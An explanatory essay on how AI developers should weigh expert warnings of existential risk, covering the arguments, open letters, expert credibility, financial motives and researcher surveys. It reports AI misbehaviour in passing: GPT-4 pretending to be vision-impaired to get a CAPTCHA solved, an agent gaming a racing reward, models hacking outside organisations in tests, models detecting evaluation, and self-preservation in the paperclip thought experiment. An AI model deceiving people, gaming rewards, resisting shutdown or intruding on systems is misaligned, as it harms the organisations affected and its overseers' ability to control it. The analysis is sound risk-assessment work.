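# How AI developers should weigh expert warnings of existential risk from their own systems

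## The warnings and the companies they address

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. This includes a world where people survive but can never again change its course. Warnings about this risk predate the AI industry. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the first mathematicians to think seriously about machine intelligence, said he expected machines to end up in charge of people. Within ten years Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

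An expert warning is a public or internal statement, by someone with relevant knowledge, that a developer's work carries existential risk. Many of the people who now give these warnings help build the systems, or used to, at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. A developer has to judge how seriously to take a warning while making money from the work in question.

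### Why some researchers expect it

The usual argument has four steps. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) is a convenient guide to them because it presents the argument fairly and then concludes that the danger is remote.

The warnings start from the prospect of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a machine that far outperforms people in almost every kind of intellectual work they care about. The most likely route there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion". In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Later evidence has undercut that judgement. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing,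 published in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Full recursive self-improvement has not arrived, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, though the company warned earlier in 2026 that it could come before people are ready.

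More capable systems would be welcome if they reliably did what people wanted. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover, and it remains unsolved. Brookings gives small examples of failure. Developers trained an agent to play a racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to get past a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps bots out of websites) by hiring a human, and the model pretended to have a vision impairment so that the worker would agree. Faults like these do limited damage while the system can do only a few things.

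A slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous because of the subgoals that come with it. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system has the task of making paper clips. Without any malice, it takes resources from everything else to make more of them. It also acquires a reason to protect itself from people, who would want to stop it, because it can't make paper clips if it is stopped. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited living computer scientists, considers survival as a subgoal to be "the most dangerous scenario".

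Engineers normally notice faults in software and fix them, but the argument concludes that this approach fails. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. A system that is cleverer than its overseers and has a reason to avoid correction might cause this. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, suggested that such a system could spread new pathogens or persuade people to start a nuclear war, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He added that people are badly placed to guess the method, just as chimpanzees could not list the ways humans might wipe them out. He also stressed that his fears are not about the systems of 2026.

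The conclusion depends on every step of the argument, so sceptics can reject it at different points. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, rejects the step about capability. In 2025 he argued that large language models were heading for a technological dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. That view fits poorly with the later use of such models to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, accepts that AI is advancing fast but told AFP that the situation "is still controllable". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks the arguments are science fiction and help the companies to recruit, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether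 AI could truly spell humanity’s end*.

Some of what the warnings describe has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three other organisations. The models did things nobody had asked them to do, as the argument about goals predicts. But ABC News notes that people had switched off some guardrails beforehand, and The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that OpenAI was able to pause its testing afterwards. So these were failures of containment that people could still correct.

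Misuse is the other route to catastrophe, and it doesn't require a system with misaligned goals. A state, group or individual could deliberately use a capable system to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a disease that kills most of the world's population. Russell thinks misuse is the greater danger over the next year or two. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Such requests are hard to police because the same research could serve vaccine development. The case that misuse could cause a nuclear catastrophe looks weaker for now. According to Gulf News, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, concluded in 2025 that safeguards in command systems rule out an AI-caused launch "at present".

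Many grave harms fall short of existential risk, so a developer has to notice which kind of harm a warning describes. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six months to a year and cause billions of dollars in damage.

### The forms a warning takes

Some warnings are technical arguments, which a reader can check premise by premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in a book that AI capability is not capped at the human level and that engineers "grow" neural networks whose plans they cannot inspect. The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is their conclusion.

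Other warnings are numerical estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but Nolan gives no timeframe for that estimate, so the two numbers may look closer than they are. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of deep learning, said in September 2026 that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Some experts avoid figures. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, spoke only of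 a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Collective statements, such as the sentence on extinction that hundreds of scientists and executives signed in 2023, sacrifice detail to gain signatories. Those who warn by resigning make a personal sacrifice. Jackson (2025) notes in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Outsiders rarely see evidence of internal objections, but Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization".

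### The main collective warnings, 2023 to 2026

- On 22 March 2023 the signatories of Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk among them, called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.
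- On 30 May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", they declared, on a level with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The text and main names are in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023); Meta's leaders did not sign.
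- On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They named loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction" among the risks and asked the companies to let staff speak about them.
- In September 2025 more than 200 people, ten Nobel Prize winners among them, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.
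- On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The wording is in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.
- On 28 July 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research.
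- On 13 October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems with advanced hacking abilities, as reported in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

Adding up the signatures would be a mistake, because the signatories agreed to very different things. Those who signed the call for red lines were also concerned about engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, while the scientists of October 2026 were mostly concerned with containment and the reporting of incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the May 2023 sentence is short because its organisers thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and wanted to remove that obstacle. The sentence commits signatories to a view about priorities but not to any particular action.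 The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. Transformer reports that none of them signed the call for red lines, although some of their senior staff did.

### What makes the case unusual

When outsiders say that a company's product is dangerous, someone other than the company usually weighs the evidence. But a frontier AI developer largely judges such warnings itself, since it mostly decides for itself whether to train the next model.

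An AI company also holds much of the evidence about its systems' risks. Hilton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how high the various risks are. They added that the companies then had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Even the companies may struggle to interpret this evidence. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its models may detect when they are being evaluated, and calls this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The same limitation applies to any safety results the company shares with outsiders.

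Developers often give the same warning themselves. In the prospectus for a share sale that could raise as much as $100 billion, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to compete in building more autonomous systems, even though it admits that safety may not keep up. LeCun has called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn of such systems while building them. Other sceptics suspect that the warnings are a sales tactic, because they make the product sound powerful.

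It is hard to tell how much the prospectus reveals about what Anthropic believes. Companies that go public have to list their risks, and a long list gives them some protection if things go wrong, but that doesn't fully explain the length of Anthropic's list. By the Hindustan Times' count, risk factors take up about 80 of the 261 main pages of Anthropic's draft, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June 2026. The comparison is rough because AI is only one of SpaceX's businesses.

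### Four questions to keep apart

A developer in this position has to decide how far to believe the warning, what to do about it, and how to treat the people who gave it. These decisions are easy to confuse. How far to believe the warning depends on the evidence and on who is speaking. That belief doesn't settle what to do, since two companies could both put the danger at 10% and still disagree about whether stopping would help if their rivals carried on. The developer may also owe the people who warn it a fair hearing, even if they turn out to be wrong.

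The remaining question is who should decide. Hilton and colleagues did not think that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. Their objection would apply even to a company whose leaders judged the risk correctly, because outsiders could not tell that they had.

OpenAI shows that a company can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. On belief, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly granted the critics' main point in May 2023 when he signed the sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A year later Quartz reported that OpenAI bound its employees by strict confidentiality agreements and that those who refused to sign lost their equity, which gave people with inside knowledge of the risk a financial reason to keep quiet about it. Seven people signed the June 2024 letter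 under their own names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. Six more signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI.

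## Judging the source: competence and motive

A developer that receives a warning usually has to check both the argument and the person making it, because equally distinguished people disagree about existential risk and nobody can run an experiment to settle the matter. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson who can't judge a subject directly can reasonably prefer one expert to another.

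### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. Nobody can yet show that they meet this standard for human extinction by AI, because nobody knows which answers are true. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it, but may still be wrong about the main question. Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk, so they can't both be right, but both are experts in this weaker sense.

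Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson often can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, but can see how well each side answers the other. If one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman takes this as some sign of who knows more, though a practised debater can give that impression without knowing more. One sceptical objection that needs an answer comes from Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras. He told Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, that he does not know how people arrive at figures of 10% or 15% "without even specifying what the pathway is", and that a long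 series of decisions, many of them still in human hands, would have to go wrong first. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a similar argument from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, that a prediction resting on a chain of ifs fails if any one of them does. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who takes the danger very seriously, answers that there are countless pathways, including one where somebody builds a malevolent system on purpose, so refuting a single pathway proves little.

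Both points are valid but incomplete. Any one long chain of steps is improbable, but the probabilities of many separate chains add up. The main question is whether the chains share a step that people could reliably block, for example by switching the system off. A developer can investigate that without deciding who is the better expert.

Credentials don't separate the two sides. The three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award split two to one, and they won it for work on neural networks, which doesn't prove they can foresee where the technology will lead. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable systems, wrote in September 2026, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*). Companies tend to promote people they consider competent, so this pattern, if real,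 would be some evidence for the warnings. But it is one employee's impression, and senior staff may have joined early because they already took the danger seriously.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. Warnings of extinction can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to do it if they came true, and an estimate of 10% could still have been reasonable if humanity survives. A developer can only check the smaller predictions that people make along the way.

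Both sides have made past judgements that count against them. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, recalled in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that Altman had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, a concern that now "seems like a quaint memory". That fairly counts against the people who gave the warning, although Hooker acknowledges that they were not talking about extinction then. On the other side, Brookings' dismissal of automated AI research has become harder to defend. In 2009 a panel of the main American AI association reviewed fears of an intelligence explosion and of losing control of AI systems. Yampolskiy reports that its members were sceptical overall. Their doubts about machines that design better machines look weaker now.

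Unlike Goldman's layperson, a frontier developer has expertise of its own. *Experts* sets aside the case of experts who judge other experts, which they do partly by comparing the others' opinions with their own. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that working out the answer themselves is unpromising for most people, because the experts have a large head start in training. A developer's staff already have that training and can test many of the warnings' premises on the company's own models. The danger is that the developer will also judge experts by whether they agree with it. If commercial pressure has already made its leaders too optimistic, they will discount everyone who disagrees with them and believe they are being rigorous.

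### When a hunch deserves trust

Many warnings rest partly on an intuition, formed over years of work, that things are heading somewhere bad. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when such intuitions deserve trust. They were an unusual team because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was impressively good.

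Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse, and intensive care nurses can spot an infection in a newborn before a blood test detects it. Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters have no comparable skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, since large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

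Existential risk from AI meets neither condition. We know of no past case in which a civilisation built superintelligence, so there are no known cues and nobody has had any feedback. A researcher's intuition therefore deserves little weight without supporting reasons, whether it is that AI will end badly or that it will be fine. The researcher's confidence is no guide to whether the intuition is reliable. Kahneman and Klein found that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy, and that they can't tell from the inside whether a hunch comes from skill. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

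The two conditions apply to intuition, but most warnings contain more than intuition. Staff at a frontier developer get fast feedback on whether a model breaks out of a test environment or whether a safeguard stops a determined user. An employee who reports that containment keeps failing is more like the nurse than the stock picker. It makes sense for a developer to separate what the person has observed from what the person extrapolates from it, and to give the observations more weight.

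### Building, safeguarding and forecasting

Kahneman and Klein add that people who are skilled at one task often lack skill at a related one, a pattern they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at noticing fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

Expertise in AI has at least three separate parts: building models, making them safe, and forecasting what will happen. Coxon, whose resignation set off the argument of September 2026, had spent three years on pretraining research, according to TechSpot. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so Coxon could speak from experience about how quickly capabilities were improving. That work gives no special insight into alignment, let alone the probability of extinction by 2030.

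Hubinger's warning also has two parts. Besides the estimate of more than 10%, TechCentral.ie quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The statement about the plan is better evidence, because Hubinger works on alignment and would know whether a plan existed. The percentage is a forecast, and alignment research doesn't train anyone to make forecasts like that.

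Sceptics who build AI have the opposite gap. Yampolskiy calls them the "wrong experts" and compares them to a cement expert who is asked where a building's emergency exits should go. The comparison is a little unfair to the builders, since whether a future system would resist being switched off depends partly on how people train it. Still, data could show whether AI researchers who dismiss the danger know the arguments for it.

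Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that Yampolskiy puts P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 99%, while LeCun puts it at practically zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with various technical concepts.

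The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group wanted to build highly capable AI sooner and knew less of the safety literature.

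Instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's paper-clip machine, is that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. In the survey, 63% of all respondents and 70% of the academics among them had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Among those who knew the research on overseeing systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who did not.

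Field concludes that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, and people can't have refuted an argument they have never heard. But causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. They also have more reason to answer a survey about it, as Field admits, and nine in ten of those invited did not answer. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was modest, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

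Two further results suggest that ignorance alone doesn't explain the respondents' opinions. Field randomly assigned them a short passage to read, in some cases a warning by Russell or another writer, and their opinions hardly changed. This is a weak test, because the passages took less than five minutes to read. Also, 51% of respondents expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation, so many were familiar with the idea without knowing the term for it.

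The sceptics had gaps in their knowledge, but so did the most worried respondents, who knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did. A company could easily check for such gaps among its own staff by asking a sceptic to explain instrumental convergence and say where the argument fails, and asking a worried colleague to explain how current models are trained.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

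Some critics think that the experts' competence is irrelevant because their warnings are insincere. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that scrutinises automated decision-making. The argument has three premises.

One claim about motive is that AI companies gain when politicians worry about the distant future. In early 2023, European lawmakers were drafting the AI Act with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in mind, and rules on those would have been expensive for the companies. The claim seems right, at least for that period.

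Another premise is that the warnings worked. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. The order of events fits the charge but doesn't establish that the talk of extinction led her to do so.

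The remaining premise, and the strongest part of the case, is that executives don't act as if they believed their own warnings. Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023, and none of them paused. Hooker likewise asks why Altman and Amodei don't act on their fears when they control the technology. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone only gives its rivals the lead. Infobae's *Jacob Coxon, el ingeniero que renunció a Anthropic, volvió a advertir* (2026) reports that Coxon described staff who felt trapped in a race. The race may be a poor excuse for carrying on, but people who cite it can still be sincerely afraid.

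Kayser-Bril concludes that talk of existential risk is a strategy, but one that differs from the tobacco companies' strategy. Tobacco executives met in a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to keep calling for more research. Kayser-Bril doubts that AI executives held any such meeting and thinks they more likely noticed the power of the story and pushed ahead with it. This shows that they benefited from the warnings, but leaves open whether they also believed them.

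If an expert has a reason to lie about existential risk, the warning loses its value as evidence of danger, but it doesn't become evidence of safety. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) take roughly this position in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They argue that the leaders who called for a slowdown may have had selfish reasons, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies encourage rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Ravindran told Warrier (2026), in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, that the West spreads fear "because they want to control a moat", meaning a lasting advantage over competitors. Hooker objects that calls for a slowdown come from a few large companies that would then set the pace for everyone else. In 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, had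 already called the statement on extinction "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*.

If capture were the whole explanation, the industry should want strict rules, but what it has sought is mixed. Reuters, as quoted by TechCentral.ie, reported that the biggest AI companies want less regulation around the world, or else to shape the rules as governments write them. Wanting to shape the rules fits the critics' account. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs (American campaign groups that can spend without limit) backed by Meta and OpenAI had attacked AI safety advocates as "doomers". Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. It would be odd for an industry to impose a story and also pay to discredit the people who tell it. The companies,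 and perhaps the departments within them, probably want different things.

Defenders of the warnings reply that the fear is older than the AI companies. Turing, Wiener and Good had all described it by 1965, and the sceptical panel of 2009 met before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies could still have borrowed the idea for their own purposes.

Coxon's testimony bears more directly on motive. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote on leaving, "This is not a marketing stunt", and added that executives tone down their language for the press and express fear in private. Infobae reports that some colleagues had considered buying land in case society became unstable. If the warnings were marketing, one would expect alarm in public and calm in private. For outsiders this is hearsay from one former employee, but a developer's leaders know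 what they say to each other in private. The charge of hype should therefore concern the public much more than a company deciding what to believe, and it doesn't apply to critics who have nothing to sell.

### Pay that rewards reassurance

Financial interest pushes most AI employees the other way. Goldman illustrates this effect with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Reports reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of cases when non-profit organisations sponsored the research and 5% when drug companies did, a gap that can arise without anyone lying.

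Yampolskiy thinks AI researchers underrate the danger because their salaries, stock options, reputations and future jobs depend on development continuing. People who warn for a living have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract money, and alignment researchers could do the same. There is also some money in publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other content about AI safety. That is small compared with the value of shares in a leading AI company, but it may matter a great deal to the person receiving it.

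Statements that go against the speaker's interest are therefore the most informative. Hinton's departure from Google is one example. Coxon may have given up a good deal of money. Jagran, a Hindi-language news site, mentions unconfirmed talk that the resignation came about two months before Coxon's shares vested, but adds that this would not prove the warning right.

In September 2026, several other insiders who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they doubted that AI would cause mass death, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*. Some replied with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there found the new fear exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent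 seven years at DeepMind, said that people had discussed the idea for years and that staff "did not wake up last week" thinking AI would kill everyone.

These comments vary in how much they contradict the warnings. Fraser rejects inevitability, but someone can put the risk at 10% without believing that catastrophe is inevitable. Jain mostly denies that the fear is new. Jain founded an AI safety research company in the summer of 2026 and would presumably gain from public alarm, so financial interest doesn't easily explain Jain's cool response to the warnings. The complaint about missing detail is the most serious, and it matches Ravindran's. The commenters did take some AI risks seriously, including hackers getting past a model's safeguards and the growing military use of AI.

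Coxon told the BBC that everyone at the companies has the danger in mind every day. That can't be literally true if the BBC found employees who don't, but both accounts may be honest, because employees mostly hear from the colleagues they choose to talk to. A resignation letter and a handful of interviews can't show what share of the staff is afraid, but a company could find out with an anonymous survey.

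### What a costly warning is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a warning should change the probability someone gives to a danger being real. The odds after the warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the company's work will end in catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. An employee posts a warning online without giving anything up, and the manager thinks such a post is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Suppose instead that a researcher resigns and forfeits a fortune to give the same warning, and the manager thinks this is ten times as likely if the danger is real. The odds become 10 to 19, or about 34%.

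| Evidence (invented) | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| A warning that costs nothing | 2 | 2 to 19 | about 9.5% |
| A costly resignation | 10 | 10 to 19 | about 34% |

A ratio of ten is generous, because giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can be wrong. If this researcher would have been just as frightened in a world where AI was safe, the ratio is one and the manager should stay at 5%. The sacrifice counts as evidence of risk only to the extent that the researcher's fear depends on the facts, so the manager has to judge competence and motive together.

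The ratio also applies only if the manager had this particular researcher in mind beforehand. Usually the manager learns only that somebody has resigned. Suppose the company has 3,000 employees and each has a 0.1% chance of resigning in alarm when there is no real danger. The probability that none of them resigns is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, so there is a 95% chance that at least one does. Even if real danger made such a resignation certain, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. The manager's credence would rise from 5% to 5.2%.

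The number of people who resign is more informative. On the same assumptions, a safe company would lose about three people in this way. If real danger raised each employee's chance of resigning to 1%, the company would lose about thirty, so a single resignation would be at least mildly good news. But real employees influence each other, and those with the most shares have the most reason to stay, so a lack of resignations is weaker evidence of safety than the arithmetic suggests. A company that wants to learn more from a single departure can list in advance the few people whose departure would matter most. If the head of alignment research is on that list and then leaves in alarm, the company can't dismiss the resignation as one to be expected in a large workforce.

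### Why warnings from one circle count for less

The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that senior scientists at rival companies backed Coxon's warning within days, and Zeteo describes a long list of current employees who agreed with it online. Multiplying the odds again for each of them would assume that each one adds independent evidence. In the invented example, a second free warning with a ratio of two would take the manager from 9.5% to about 17%.

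That is correct only if the second person adds something. Goldman shows why with a short proof. Call the first expert X and the second Y, and let H be the claim that the danger is real. The likelihood ratio for both warnings together is the ratio for X's warning multiplied by

P(Y warns, given that X warns and H is true) ÷ P(Y warns, given that X warns and H is false).

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, this fraction equals one and Y's warning adds no information. This is true even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. The manager should stay at 9.5%, even if a hundred more people like Y gave the same warning.

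The people who warned in September 2026 had many ties to one another. That July, Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where Hubinger and Marks worked. Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, and warned while announcing a move to OpenAI's non-profit safety team, as Chivers reports. Hinton, asked about a 10% risk, was commenting on a figure Hubinger had just made public. People in such a circle read the same papers and hear the same arguments at work, so one mistake in those arguments could mislead them all. Competition between some of their employers does little to prevent this.

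It would be wrong to count them as one person, though. The logician John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because specialists in the same field often share an influence, but accepted that a second opinion adds weight if its holder has separate evidence or has seriously tried to refute the first expert's reasons. Christiano's opinion may add weight in this way. According to Chivers, Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, so agreeing with Coxon meant giving up a considered position. A developer can look for more cases like this by asking people to write down their views, and what would change their minds, before they hear what their colleagues think.

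Sceptics need the same scrutiny. If several engineers answer a warning with "Lol", they may have examined the argument independently and found the same flaw, or they may have learned from each other that laughing is the normal response.

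## What surveys and forecasts of experts show

People who warn in public have chosen to speak up, and many of them know each other. Surveys also reach researchers who would never sign a letter or resign in protest, so they give developers a better idea of how common the fear is among people who understand the technology, though they can't show that the fear is justified. The best-known estimates run from 0.38% to 25%, but they come from different groups answering different questions, and some of the highest percentages cited aren't about extinction.

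### The largest survey of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The journal version appeared in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts, the research organisation that ran the survey, invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues for AI research and offered them payment for taking part. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

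Almost all respondents estimated the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that someone will eventually build it, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

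Each respondent also received, at random, one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual meaning of existential risk:

- The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause this outcome. The median was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%.
- Another version added a limit of 100 years. The median was again 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%.
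- The last version named a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The median was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%.

The mean answer to the general version was 16.2%, much higher than the median (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A few high answers can produce this gap between the mean and the median. If ten hypothetical respondents answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%, with the two highest answers contributing almost three quarters of the mean.

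The median better describes a typical researcher. A manager who uses the mean treats every respondent as equally likely to be right, which makes sense if the manager can't tell good forecasters from bad ones. But a few people who answer 70% without much thought can shift the mean a lot.

Medians can also exaggerate small differences between groups, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median probability was 10% for losing control of AI and 5% for AI ending humanity's control over its future in any way, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more probable. This inconsistency mostly reflects the rounding. When 47% of answers are at 10% or above, the median is 5%, and when 51% are, it is 10%. A gap of four percentage points between two random groups of this size could be chance.

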